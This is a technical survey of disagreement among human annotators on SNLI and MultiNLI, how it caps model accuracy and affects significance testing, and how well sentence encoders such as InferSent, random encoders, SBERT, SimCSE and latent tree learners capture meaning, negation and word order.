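When the five votes on an SNLI or MultiNLI pair split three to two, one different voter could have changed the official label. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels per pair for pairs like these. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, covers 1,514 pairs from SNLI's development set and 1,599 from the matched half of MultiNLI's, plus 1,532 items from a related task about choosing between explanations.

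Careless answers look like disagreement, so Nie and colleagues screened the workers with easy pairs on which more than 95% of earlier workers had agreed. About 40% of applicants failed the opening test of five such pairs. After that, one in ten pairs was a check, and the researchers blocked anyone whose accuracy on the checks fell below 75%.

They then compared the new majorities with the original labels. They also had a second group of 100 people label 200 pairs from each corpus.

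| | SNLI pairs | MultiNLI pairs |
|---|---|---|
| New majority differs from original label | 25.0% | 31.8% |
| The same pairs, as a share of the whole development set | 3.8% | 5.1% |
| RoBERTa-large, accuracy on original labels | 74.9% | 67.4% |
| RoBERTa-large, accuracy on new majorities | 78.7% | 63.5% |
| Majority of the second group, accuracy on original labels | 77.5% | 66.0% |
| Majority of the second group, accuracy on new majorities | 94.0% | 86.0% |

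Some of the changes are large. One caption describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music." Three of the original five annotators chose entailment, but 93 of the new 100 chose neutral.

Chance can produce changes like these. If 60% of people favour entailment and 40% favour neutral, five randomly chosen voters will return a majority for neutral 32% of the time. If the split is 90% to 10%, they do so less than 1% of the time. (The original five were not quite a random sample, since one of them had written the hypothesis.)

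Nie and colleagues also grouped the pairs by how much the 100 voters agreed and scored nine fine-tuned models on each group. Accuracy fell from about 90% where agreement was highest to about 50% where it was lowest, which is little better than always choosing the most common label. Part of this fall is unavoidable, because when 100 people split almost evenly, another 100 might favor a different label.

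### Three readings of one pair

Vote counts do not show why people disagree. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*, Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) asked annotators to explain their labels for 122 MultiNLI pairs. The original annotators had disagreed about most of these pairs. In one pair, the premise is that most pundits side with George Stephanopoulos in arguing that only air strikes would be politically palatable, and the hypothesis is that he "has a very large pundit following due to his stance on air strikes".

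| Label | Share of choices | One annotator's reason |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | 40% | If most pundits side with him, he has a very large following. |
| neutral | 30% | "Most" could mean two pundits out of three, and they may follow him for other reasons. |
| contradiction | 30% | Nobody gains a large following overnight, so his must predate this issue. |

All three annotators understood the sentences. The first two disagree about whether "most" implies "very many", while the third accepts that he has a large following but rejects the stated cause. In 28 of the 122 pairs, Jiang and colleagues found annotators who, like these, answered different questions about the same hypothesis. They also found plain mistakes, but only six responses came from annotators misreading a sentence.

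### Noise or stable differences

Before ChaosNLI, *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences* (Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, 2019) tested whether such disagreement is noise. Fifty people rated each of 500 pairs, 100 from each of five datasets including SNLI and MultiNLI, on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". If every pair has one right answer and people are merely imprecise, the ratings for a pair should cluster around one value, with more spread for difficult pairs. If people hold two stable views, the ratings should form two clusters, and new ratings should fall into the same two.

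For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski held back ten ratings and fitted both a single bell curve and a mixture that could use several curves to the rest. The mixture usually predicted the held-back ratings at least as well as the single curve. In about 20% of pairs, it had a second curve with more than a fifth of the weight. The results support the usual assumption of a single answer for most pairs, where one curve was enough, but contradict it for a sizeable minority.

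People might also disagree because an isolated sentence gives them too little context. In a separate experiment, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski gave raters a full paragraph instead of a sentence as the premise, and the variance of the ratings rose from 0.41 to 0.56. Longer texts are more tiring to judge, which could explain the rise, but the extra context did not reduce the disagreement.

The opposing view is that a disputed pair can still have one correct label. *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* (2020) describes such a case, using sentences like "She started the book", which leave an action such as reading unstated. Annotators disagreed because they found it hard to imagine a different scenario, but typically only one label was correct. Collecting more votes on such a pair measures its difficulty rather than the number of valid readings.

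In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from valid differences. Four annotators labelled 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs and gave a reason for each label. At least a month later, they judged everyone's reasons, including their own, without being told who wrote them. A label counted as an error if the people who had chosen it rejected all their own reasons for it. In one pair, the premise is that a newspaper price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the price was 5 or 6 cents, not $5, but later rejected that reason. Two others had chosen neutral because the premise gives no maximum price.

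The annotators had given 878 different labels to the 500 pairs, and by this standard 129 of them, or 15%, were errors. The remaining labels still averaged 1.5 per pair. Under an alternative standard that required approval from two of the other three annotators, the average fell to 1.28. Error therefore explains part of the disagreement, though the method may also count some defensible labels as errors because annotators abandoned them after reading other people's reasons. Unpopular labels are not necessarily errors either, since only 35 of the 100 labels with the fewest votes in ChaosNLI were errors.

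Difficulty with logical words explains little of the disagreement. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to tag negation, quantifiers and similar features in ChaosNLI. These features accounted for only a few per cent of the variation in how much people disagreed. For example, people disagreed about whether the premise "Tourist Information offices can be very helpful" implies that some of these offices are very unhelpful: 25 chose entailment, 49 neutral and 26 contradiction. Logical words could matter more in the full datasets, since ChaosNLI contains only pairs on which the original annotators had already disagreed.

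### A practical ceiling on accuracy

These results put a practical ceiling on accuracy. A model that always gave the majority's answer would score about 96% on SNLI's development set and 95% on MultiNLI's, assuming the original labels are right for the pairs that Nie and colleagues did not relabel. Relabeling those pairs would probably change some of their labels too, which would lower the ceiling a little.

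A model can score above this ceiling only by matching labels that most people would not choose. Cues in the hypothesis can help it do so, because they hint at the writer's intended label, which was one of the original five votes. There is some evidence that this happens on MultiNLI. All nine of Nie and colleagues' fine-tuned models matched the original labels more often than the new majorities. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six language models given only a few worked examples in their prompts, and five of them matched the new majorities more often. Llama 3.1 70B matched 57.7% of the original labels and 67.5% of the new majorities. But on SNLI, where the cues are stronger, the fine-tuned models also matched the new majorities more often, so the writers' habits cannot be the whole explanation.

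Disputed pairs account for a large share of a good model's errors. ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs are 15% of the development set. RoBERTa-large got 25.1% of them wrong by the original labels, which is 380 errors, or 3.9 points of accuracy on the whole set. Liu and colleagues measured an overall error rate of 8.3% for RoBERTa on SNLI's test set. If the development and test figures are comparable, nearly half of the model's errors are on these pairs.

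A higher score may therefore reflect better guesses about close votes rather than better sentence representations. One caption describes a person gliding under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety with the parachute". Fifty people chose entailment and fifty chose neutral; the official label is entailment. An encoder might accurately represent the difference between gliding and falling, lead its classifier to answer "neutral", and be marked wrong, while an encoder that misses the difference might be marked right. Researchers can reduce this problem by also reporting accuracy on the pairs where people agree, because a wrong answer on those is a clearer mistake.

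### Sampling error and paired comparison

Even with perfect labels, a small difference between two scores may be due to the choice of test pairs. Suppose an encoder scores 85% on 9,800 pairs, about the size of either development set. The standard error, which is the typical distance between this score and the one the encoder would get on an endless supply of similar pairs, is

√(0.85 × 0.15 / 9,800) = 0.0036, or 0.36 percentage points.

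If researchers test a second encoder on a separate sample of the same size, the standard error of the difference is √(0.36² + 0.36²), or 0.51 points. A half-point gap is then about one standard error, so two equally good encoders would show a gap at least that large about a third of the time.

Researchers usually test both encoders on the same pairs, which allows a more precise comparison. Only the pairs that exactly one encoder gets right affect the difference in accuracy. If encoder A alone is right on b pairs and encoder B alone on c pairs, the difference is (b − c)/n, where n is the number of test pairs, and its standard error is about √(b + c)/n. McNemar's test, which Jiang and colleagues used to compare ways of prompting a language model, is based on these two counts.

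In each row below, A leads by 50 pairs out of 9,800, or half a point:

| Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 225 | 175 | 0.20 points | 2.5 |
| 825 | 775 | 0.41 points | 1.25 |
| 1,275 | 1,225 | 0.51 points | 1.0 |

The last row is roughly what two 85% encoders would produce if their errors were unrelated, and its standard error is the same as for separate samples. Pairing usually lowers the standard error because models tend to fail on the same items. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) measured this overlap for 32 language models on ChaosNLI and found their errors so strongly correlated that the models amounted to only about two independent voters. Sentence encoders' errors may overlap less. Researchers can count b and c directly if they keep each model's answers, but they can't work out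 both from two published accuracy scores.

A paired test compares two trained models, however, and a claim about encoder designs needs more. Training the same design again from a different random start gives a somewhat different score. Suppose, for illustration, that this variation has a standard deviation of 0.3 points. With one run of each design, the standard error for the first row rises from 0.20 to

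√(0.20² + 0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.47 points,

so the half-point gap is again about one standard error. Averaging over several runs of each design reduces the added part.

These calculations don't account for errors in the labels, which are the same for both encoders. In MultiNLI's development set, 508 original labels differ from the majority of the new labels, about ten times the 50 pairs that make up a half-point gap in accuracy. A statistically significant difference can therefore come largely from matching labels that most people would reject.

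### Comparing answers with the whole vote

Pavlick and Kwiatkowski argued for evaluating sentence representations by how well they predict the full distribution of people's judgements, rather than one aggregate label. A classifier already gives each label a probability, so researchers can compare that probability with the share of annotators who chose the label.

Nie and colleagues measured this with Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On the MultiNLI pairs, the distance between two groups of 100 people was 0.07. The best of the nine models, BERT-base, scored 0.31, slightly worse than the 0.30 for a rule that gives every label a probability of one third. BERT-base had the second-lowest accuracy of the nine. On the SNLI pairs, all nine models beat the equal-probability rule, but the best scored 0.22, compared with 0.06 for people.

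A poor match doesn't prove that a model's vectors lack the alternative readings. Training on single labels rewards a classifier for putting nearly all its probability on one answer, even if the vectors contain evidence for two. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) cites earlier work in which training on the distribution of votes brought models closer to people's judgements and improved their single-label accuracy. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) describes fine-tuning RoBERTa and DeBERTa, a related model, on the individual votes for 17,986 pairs before testing them on ChaosNLI.

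Madaan and colleagues found that larger language models came closer to the human label distributions, and that the match improved steadily during training. But every model's distribution still differed from the human one much more than the distributions of two groups of people differ from each other. The team also inspected 40 MultiNLI items that Llama 3.1 405B got wrong and found that every one was open to some interpretation. Some of the model's correct answers were equally debatable. For one pair, it chose the official label, contradiction, while 48 of ChaosNLI's 100 voters, the largest group, chose entailment.

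Combining models makes up little of the difference. Li and colleagues took one label per pair from each of their 32 models and compared the share of models choosing each label with the share of ChaosNLI's 100 annotators choosing it. On MultiNLI, the mean squared error was 0.197. A single randomly drawn human label would have an expected error of 0.454, and averaging m such labels divides this by m. The 32 models together therefore had about the same error as 2.3 human labels (0.454/0.197). On SNLI, the equivalent was 3.75 labels. Li and colleagues estimate that adding any number of similar models would raise these figures only to about 2.4 and 4.0, because the models often depart from human opinion in the same ways.

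## InferSent, an encoder trained on SNLI

If SNLI accuracy reflects how well an encoder represents meaning, an accurate encoder's vectors should also be useful for tasks other than inference. Conneau and colleagues tested this in 2017 with InferSent, a sentence encoder they trained on SNLI and then applied to twelve other tasks. On most of them, it beat encoders trained on unlabelled text. This was the strongest early evidence that training on natural language inference could produce general sentence vectors. Researchers later compared InferSent with untrained encoders and tested it on sentences whose meaning depends on word order.

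### How InferSent builds a vector

InferSent starts from GloVe, a published set of word vectors with 300 numbers each, and leaves them unchanged. One LSTM processes the words from left to right and another from right to left. Joining their states gives 4,096 numbers for each word, which depend on the word and on the words around it. Max pooling then keeps the largest value across the words for each of the 4,096 positions, so every sentence gets a vector of the same length. For example, if there were only two numbers per word, a three-word sentence with the states (0.2, −0.1), (0.9, 0.3) and (0.1, 0.5) would get the vector (0.9, 0.5).

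InferSent scored 84.5% on SNLI's test set, about seven points more than Bowman and colleagues' LSTM. Conneau and colleagues also trained six other encoders on SNLI. The last column below gives average accuracy on the development sets of the other tasks, with larger tasks counting for more. (A GRU is a simpler relative of the LSTM.)

| Encoder | SNLI test | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, max pooling (InferSent) | 84.5 | 85.2 |
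| Convolutional network | 83.4 | 82.0 |
| BiLSTM with attention | 82.5 | 82.1 |
| GRU | 81.8 | 81.7 |
| GRU in both directions | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| LSTM | 80.7 | 79.5 |
| BiLSTM, mean pooling | 78.2 | 83.1 |

InferSent ranks first in both columns, but the other encoders rank quite differently in the two. The BiLSTM with mean pooling has the lowest SNLI score and the second-highest score on the other tasks. The rank correlation between the columns is 0.21 for all seven encoders and −0.26 without InferSent. Seven encoders are too few for a reliable correlation, but they are enough to show that an encoder can score several points higher than another on SNLI and still do worse on the other tasks.

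Conneau and colleagues suspect that some encoders adapt too closely to the biases of SNLI. An encoder with attention, for instance, can focus on the parts of a sentence that matter for SNLI and neglect the rest. Training InferSent with Adam, a different optimisation algorithm, took half as many passes through SNLI but produced vectors that did worse on the other tasks.

### Transfer to other tasks

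Conneau and colleagues released their evaluation procedure as a tool called SentEval. It freezes the encoder, computes a vector for each sentence of a new task, and trains a logistic regression classifier on those vectors. The encoder learns nothing from the new task, so the score depends on what this simple classifier can extract from the vectors.

The table shows accuracy on seven of the tasks. SkipThought, the best earlier encoder, was trained on novels to predict the sentences before and after each sentence. Its figures are for an improved version.

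| Task | Averaged GloVe vectors | Untrained BiLSTM | SkipThought | InferSent, SNLI | InferSent, SNLI and MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 78.7 | 77.5 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 81.1 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 79.8 | 80.7 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 84.6 |
| Product reviews (CR) | 78.5 | 81.3 | 83.1 | 84.6 | 86.3 |
| Opinion polarity (MPQA) | 87.6 | 88.7 | 89.3 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 91.6 | 89.6 | 93.7 | 92.1 | 92.4 |
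| Type of question (TREC) | 83.6 | 85.8 | 88.4 | 88.7 | 88.2 |
| Inference (SICK) | 78.6 | 83.4 | 79.5 | 86.3 | 86.3 |

InferSent beat SkipThought on every task here except SUBJ. It trained for less than a day on 570,000 sentence pairs, while SkipThought needed a month and 64 million sentences. InferSent's vectors were also better for judging similarity directly. On the STS14 test, the cosine of the angle between two sentences' vectors had a correlation of 0.68 with people's similarity ratings, compared with 0.44 for SkipThought.

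The choice of training task seems to matter. When Conneau and colleagues trained the same BiLSTM on the sentiment of film reviews, it did worse than the SNLI-trained version on every task they compared, scoring 83.1% on SICK inference and 83.7% on product reviews. Their explanation is that inference forces a model to encode the meaning of its input, but the sentiment dataset is also much smaller than SNLI, which could explain part of the difference.

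The untrained BiLSTM makes that explanation less convincing. Its weights are random, yet it scored 83.4% on SICK inference, only three points below InferSent and four above SkipThought. Each of the three encoders was paired with a new classifier trained on SICK. Most of InferSent's score on SICK therefore didn't require training on SNLI.

### Three encoders without training

In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) followed up this result with three kinds of encoder that use random weights to turn GloVe vectors into a sentence vector of 4,096 numbers. They trained only the logistic regression for each task.

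The simplest multiplies every word vector by the same random matrix and then pools the results, for instance by taking the maximum at each position. This random projection ignores word order. The random LSTM has the same architecture as InferSent, without the training. The third, an echo state network, processes the words in sequence and updates its state by the rule

new state = (1 − α) × old state + α × f(A × word vector + B × old state + b),

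where A, B and b are random, f is a fixed function and α sets how quickly the state changes. The designer keeps B small enough that the influence of early words fades. Wieting and Kiela ran this network in both directions and took the maximum at each position.

They compared these encoders with a copy of InferSent they had trained on SNLI and MultiNLI. The copy corrects how the original pooled over the blank symbols that pad short sentences, so some scores differ from the earlier ones. The SICK relatedness and STS scores are correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the other scores are accuracies.

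| Task | Averaged GloVe | Random projection | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | InferSent's lead over best random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 77.3 | 77.4 | 77.2 | 78.1 | 79.7 | 1.6 |
| Film reviews (SST) | 80.0 | 81.8 | 81.5 | 83.0 | 83.5 | 0.5 |
| Product reviews (CR) | 78.6 | 79.5 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 3.4 |
| Opinion polarity (MPQA) | 87.6 | 88.3 | 87.9 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 0.4 |
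| Subjective or objective (SUBJ) | 91.3 | 91.9 | 91.9 | 92.6 | 92.6 | 0.0 |
| Type of question (TREC) | 81.5 | 88.8 | 86.5 | 87.9 | 90.8 | 2.0 |
| Paraphrase (MRPC) | 72.9 | 73.9 | 74.1 | 73.4 | 76.4 | 2.3 |
| Inference (SICK) | 78.7 | 82.7 | 81.8 | 83.1 | 84.1 | 1.0 |
| Relatedness (SICK) | 80.2 | 85.5 | 85.5 | 86.1 | 88.5 | 2.4 |
| Similarity (STS) | 70.5 | 68.5 | 72.4 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 2.9 |

InferSent leads the best random encoders by an average of 1.7 points. This comparison slightly favours the random encoders because it uses the best one for each task, but InferSent leads the echo state network alone by only 1.8 points. Across the ten tasks, averaged GloVe vectors have a mean score of 79.9, the best random encoders 82.9 and InferSent 84.5. Untrained encoders therefore achieve nearly two thirds of InferSent's gain over averaged GloVe vectors.

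Random weights can help because a linear classifier is more likely to be able to separate classes after a nonlinear function maps the data into a space with more dimensions, as Thomas Cover proved in 1965. Longer vectors therefore raise scores by themselves, so it is unfair to compare InferSent's 4,096 numbers with a 300-number average of word vectors. In *Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Sentence Embeddings*, Eger, Rücklé and Gurevych (2019) found that averaged word vectors also improve as they get longer, and that some well-known encoders barely beat an average of the same size.

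Eger and colleagues found a similar problem with cosine similarity. On the STS test, averaged GloVe vectors had a correlation of 0.41 with human ratings, and InferSent's had 0.67. After they rescaled all the vectors in a standard way, GloVe reached 0.62 and InferSent stayed at 0.67, so most of InferSent's apparent advantage in capturing meaning came from the scale of the vectors.

InferSent was still ahead on nine of the ten tasks and level on the other, so training on inference data had some effect. But a classifier can do well on most of these tasks if it can tell which words a sentence contains, and GloVe already supplies that information. Good transfer scores are therefore weak evidence that an encoder represents how the words combine. On a probing task that tests whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, the echo state network scored 62.9% and InferSent 57.3%.

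### Why a bag-of-words baseline proves little

In *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings*, Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2018) reject the common argument that an encoder must represent relations between words, such as their order, if it outscores a bag-of-words model. They trained a classifier on the averaged GloVe vectors of premise and hypothesis, and it scored 54.0% on SNLI. Their copy of InferSent scored 84.8%.

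The 31-point difference is weaker evidence for word order than its size suggests, because a model can score far above 54% from the words alone. Bowman and colleagues' summing encoder, which also ignores order, scored 75.3%, less than ten points below InferSent. Even fastText had reached 67% without the premise.

The baseline is weak because averaging word vectors obscures individual words. A classifier given only the average of ten word vectors may be unable to detect whether "nobody" was among them. InferSent could beat such a baseline just by preserving more information about which words are in the sentence.

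Let M be the highest accuracy that any method could reach on a dataset without using word order. An encoder that scores above M must be using order, but nobody knows M for SNLI. A baseline that ignores order and reaches accuracy B shows only that M is at least B, so an encoder can beat B and still score below M.

### Sentences that differ only in word order

Dasgupta and colleagues therefore built a test for which M is known. Their Comparisons dataset has 44,010 pairs, all generated from templates, with 14,670 of each of three types. The words occur in SNLI, in most cases about as often as there, so an unfamiliar vocabulary cannot explain a low score. Every premise has the form "X is more Y than Z". For "The woman is more cheerful than the man", the hypotheses are:

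| Type | Entailed hypothesis | Contradictory hypothesis | Averaged GloVe | InferSent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | The woman is more cheerful than the man | The man is more cheerful than the woman | 50.0% | 50.4% |
| More-less | The man is less cheerful than the woman | The woman is less cheerful than the man | 30.2% | 50.4% |
| Not | The man is not more cheerful than the woman | The woman is not more cheerful than the man | 49.0% | 45.2% |

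In each row, the two hypotheses contain the same words. A model that ignores word order must give both the same label, and since one is entailed and the other contradictory, it gets at most one of them right. Its accuracy therefore can't exceed 50%, and it falls below that only when the model answers "neutral", which is wrong for both. The baseline scored 30.2% on the more-less pairs, so it chose "neutral" about 40% of the time.

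InferSent beats the baseline by 20 points on those pairs but does no better than a model that always answers "contradiction", so its lead over the baseline doesn't show that it represents word order.

InferSent's answers followed a pattern. It labelled nearly all the "same" pairs as entailment and nearly all the more-less pairs as contradiction, and it preferred contradiction for the "not" pairs as well. Dasgupta and colleagues found regularities in SNLI that would encourage each of these habits:

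- **Overlap.** Contradictions make up a third of SNLI, but only 8.5% of the thousand pairs whose sentences share the most words. Labelling such pairs as anything other than contradiction is usually right.
- **Negation.** When a pair contains "no", "not" or "n't", it is a contradiction 58.4% of the time and an entailment 20.0% of the time.
- **Antonyms.** When the premise contains a word and the hypothesis its opposite, as with "more" and "less", the pair is a contradiction 61.2% of the time and an entailment 18.0% of the time.

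The comparison sentences share most of their words, so SNLI pairs with high word overlap are more relevant than the rest. Among the 10,000 pairs with the highest overlap, negation still predicts contradiction, at 60.0%. Dasgupta and colleagues' figures for antonyms in this group are inconsistent. They report that antonyms are five times as common in contradictions as in entailments, but also that a pair with antonyms is slightly more likely to be an entailment. The first figure and the group's label frequencies imply, by Bayes' theorem, that such a pair is about three times as likely to be a contradiction as an entailment. The evidence for the antonym shortcut in these pairs is therefore uncertain, although the pattern in SNLI as a whole is clear.

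Word order had a small effect on InferSent's answers. On the "not" pairs, it was more likely to answer "entailment" for contradictions than for entailments. A model that ignored word order would have been equally likely to answer "entailment" in both cases. The two hypotheses must therefore have received different vectors, and the difference pushed InferSent's classifier toward the wrong answer. A score near 50% shows that InferSent as a whole didn't apply the rules for comparisons, but not that the vectors lacked the necessary information, because a classifier trained on SNLI had little reason to learn how to use it.

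### Retraining with comparisons

*Analyzing machine-learned representations* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2019), the longer version of the study, considers whether InferSent's architecture or its training data was at fault. The team retrained the whole model from scratch on SNLI plus about 40,000 comparison pairs, and kept 2,000 other comparison pairs for testing.

| Training data | SNLI test | Comparisons test |
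|---|---|---|
| SNLI only | 84.8% | 45.4% |
| SNLI and comparisons | 85.0% | over 99% |
| SNLI first, then comparisons only | 56.4% | 99.8% |

The architecture can represent what the comparisons require. The models in the first two rows differ by about a tenth of a point on SNLI, well within sampling error, but one gets fewer than half of the comparisons right and the other gets nearly all of them right. Their SNLI scores therefore don't show which model handles word order in comparisons.

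High accuracy on new pairs built from familiar templates could reflect a narrow skill, so Dasgupta and colleagues varied the words. The retrained model scored 82.0% when X and Z were nouns absent from its training data, 83.2% when random vectors replaced real words, and 84.9% with longer phrases such as "the grumpy man in front of us". The model trained only on SNLI scored about 48% on the first two tests. The retrained model had therefore learned something more general than a list of sentences.

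But it had not learned a rule that applies to all content. In another experiment, Dasgupta and colleagues found that training a model on a noun phrase in only one type of pair made it worse at handling that phrase in the other type. When certain phrases appeared only in more-less pairs during training, accuracy on those phrases in "same" pairs was 67.7%, compared with 95.8% for a model that had never seen them. With the two types exchanged, the figures were 61.2% and 95.7%.

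The retraining changed the encoder and the classifier together, so it does not show whether InferSent's original vectors already contained enough information about word order. Training a new classifier on the frozen original vectors would have been a more direct test.

### NLI pairs as training material

Sentence encoders built on BERT soon replaced InferSent, but researchers still trained the new encoders on SNLI and MultiNLI. Sentence-BERT (Reimers and Gurevych, 2019) runs BERT separately on the premise and the hypothesis to produce one vector for each. As in InferSent, a classifier predicts the NLI label from the two vectors, and users discard the classifier after training.

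BERT needed this extra training to produce useful sentence vectors. The SBERT documentation page *NLI Models* reports that, on the STS test, averages of BERT's own word vectors have a correlation of 46 with human similarity ratings, compared with 58 for averaged GloVe vectors and 68 for InferSent. A model that can achieve high NLI accuracy after fine-tuning may not have useful sentence vectors beforehand.

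SimCSE, from 2021, dropped the three-way classifier. Its supervised version takes a premise, a hypothesis it entails and a hypothesis that contradicts it, and trains the encoder to place the premise nearer to the entailed sentence. For a premise a and an entailed hypothesis p, the loss is

−log [ exp(s(a, p)/τ) / Σ exp(s(a, x)/τ) ],

where s is cosine similarity, τ is a small constant, and the sum runs over p, the contradictory hypothesis and the hypotheses of the other premises in the same batch. Suppose that τ is 0.05 and, for simplicity, that the batch has only one premise. If its similarity is 0.8 to the entailed hypothesis and 0.7 to the contradictory one, the fraction is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. If both similarities are 0.8, the fraction is 0.5 and the loss is higher, so training pushes the contradictory sentence away.

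This objective is no longer natural language inference, because cosine similarity is symmetric, while entailment depends on which sentence is the premise. An encoder trained this way learns which sentences belong close together. Its success shows that NLI pairs are useful examples of similar and dissimilar sentences, but not that NLI accuracy measures the quality of a representation.

NLI pairs are still used to train sentence encoders, along with other data. *Correlation Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a biomedical embedding model trained on 72,034 triplets from eight public datasets and some synthetic examples. The eight include the combined SNLI and MultiNLI collection and a set of inference pairs about medical records. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish encoder trained with contradictory sentences as hard negatives, which training pushes away strongly, and neutral ones as soft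 negatives. The training also uses each pair in reverse order, on the grounds that similarity is symmetric.

The regularities in SNLI may limit what encoders learn from such training. An encoder learns most from contradictions that closely resemble the premise, such as those that add "not" or swap two nouns. Dasgupta and colleagues' counts suggest that SNLI has few of these. Contradictions are rare among the pairs that share the most words, and only 3.3% of contradictions involve a negation. An encoder can learn to recognize most of the others by a difference in topic or activity.

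### Negation and word order in current embeddings

Recent tests check whether embeddings can separate sentences that differ in such small ways. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to convert a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, change one element, and turn the graph back into text. From "The snake bites the tiger" it can produce "The tiger bites the snake". An embedding model fails the item if it places the original no closer to a true paraphrase than to the altered sentence.

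Li and colleagues tested 29 models. The failure rate was 29% for negation, 31% for replacing a word with its opposite and 21% for exchanging roles. A model that ignored word order would give identical vectors to sentences containing the same words, so it would fail whenever exchanging roles only reordered the words. Most current models therefore respond to word order to some degree, though not reliably.

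*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, reports a different ranking. It tests 17 models with translations instead of paraphrases. The model must place a foreign-language sentence closer to its English original than to an altered English version, so guessing would give 50%. On a set of 200 languages, the models averaged 84% for negation and 79% for exchanged roles, and negation was the easiest of the four changes tested. The best model for negation, a version of Multilingual E5, reached 94.5%. An embedding model with eight billion parameters ranked below several much smaller ones.

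Word overlap probably explains part of the disagreement about negation. In the paraphrase test, the negated sentence shares most of its words with the original, while a paraphrase may share few, so a model that responds mainly to wording will wrongly choose the negated sentence. A sentence in another language shares few words with either English version, which removes most of the negated sentence's advantage.

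*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) tested this effect with 80 pairs. One measure was how often an encoder rates a faithful restatement as more similar to the original than a reversal, where 0.5 is chance. When restatements used new words and reversals kept the old ones, the score was zero in 13 of 18 comparisons. When word overlap was balanced, the same encoders scored between 0.44 and 0.82. The samples are small, but they show that a negation test that doesn't control for shared words can make an encoder look much worse than it is.

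Some encoders still score near chance on balanced tests, and researchers have begun to add training examples of kinds that older data lacked. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes further training on triples, written by a large language model, that contrast plain, negated and hedged statements. As with the comparison sentences added to SNLI, success on new items of the same kind may not extend to others. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026) found such a limit in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, which tested whether models could retrieve restated mathematics problems. A model trained on pairs generated with the test's own prompt beat one trained on computer-verified pairs by 45 points, but by less than ten points on real problems printed in two languages.

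## Encoders that learn their own parse trees

The argument from accuracy to representation concludes that an encoder that labels sentence pairs well must combine words as the grammar of the sentence requires. This is hard to check for an LSTM encoder like InferSent, which keeps no record of which words it has grouped together. But some encoders build an explicit parse tree for every sentence, and a few learn to do so from the NLI labels alone. Researchers can compare those trees with the ones linguists draw. Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017) made this comparison in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?* and found that the most accurate encoder's trees matched the linguists' trees no better than random trees did.

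### Building a sentence vector along a tree

A parse tree divides a sentence into constituents, which are groups of words that form a unit. "I saw the man with the telescope" has two possible trees. If "the man with the telescope" is a constituent, the man has the telescope. If "saw the man" is a constituent and "with the telescope" modifies it, the speaker used the telescope to see him. All the trees in these experiments are binary, so every constituent of more than one word has two parts.

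A tree-structured encoder computes a vector for each constituent, starting with the smallest. One learned function, usually a Tree-LSTM (an LSTM adapted to take two inputs), combines the vectors of a constituent's two parts into a vector for the whole. The last vector represents the entire sentence and goes to the classifier as u or v. An ordinary LSTM is close to a special case in which the tree always branches to the left, because it combines the first two words, adds the third word to the result, then the fourth, and so on.

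SPINN, which Samuel Bowman and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds its tree with two operations. "Shift" puts the next word on a stack, and "reduce" replaces the top two items on the stack with their combined vector. For "the cat sat down", the sequence shift, shift, reduce, shift, shift, reduce, reduce produces the tree ((the cat) (sat down)). A sentence of N words takes N shifts and N − 1 reductions, and their order determines the tree. A small classifier inside SPINN picks each operation and learns to do so from trees that the Stanford Parser, a conventional program, produced for the SNLI and MultiNLI sentences. In its developers' tests, SPINN scored 83.2% on SNLI and an LSTM scored 80.6%, which looked like evidence that grammar helps.

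### Learning the tree from the label

In latent tree learning, the same kind of encoder gets no trees from a parser and has to find useful ones itself. This is difficult because merging two words is an all-or-nothing choice. Neural networks learn by calculating how a small change to each weight would affect the error, and a small change usually leaves the choice the same. *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (Wu, 2022) surveys ways around this problem, including the two used to train the encoders that Williams and colleagues tested.

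RL-SPINN, from *Learning to Compose Words into Sentences with Reinforcement Learning* (Yogatama et al., 2016), is a version of SPINN that samples its operations from probabilities it adjusts during training. After it builds the sentence vectors, it receives a reward based on the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, and sequences of operations that earn a high reward become more likely. Because the reward comes only after the tree is complete, it does not identify which operations helped. There are also many trees to try. A four-word sentence has five binary trees, while a 14-word sentence, about the average length of an SNLI premise, has 742,900.

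With these learned trees, the encoder scored 80.5% on SNLI. It scored 78.5% with the Stanford Parser's trees and 80.2% when it combined words from left to right.

ST-Gumbel, from Choi, Yoo and Lee (2017), in *Learning to Compose Task-Specific Tree Structures*, makes the choice differentiable instead. At every step it computes a combined vector hᵢ for each pair of neighbours and compares these vectors with a learned vector q. The probability of merging pair i is

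vᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ).

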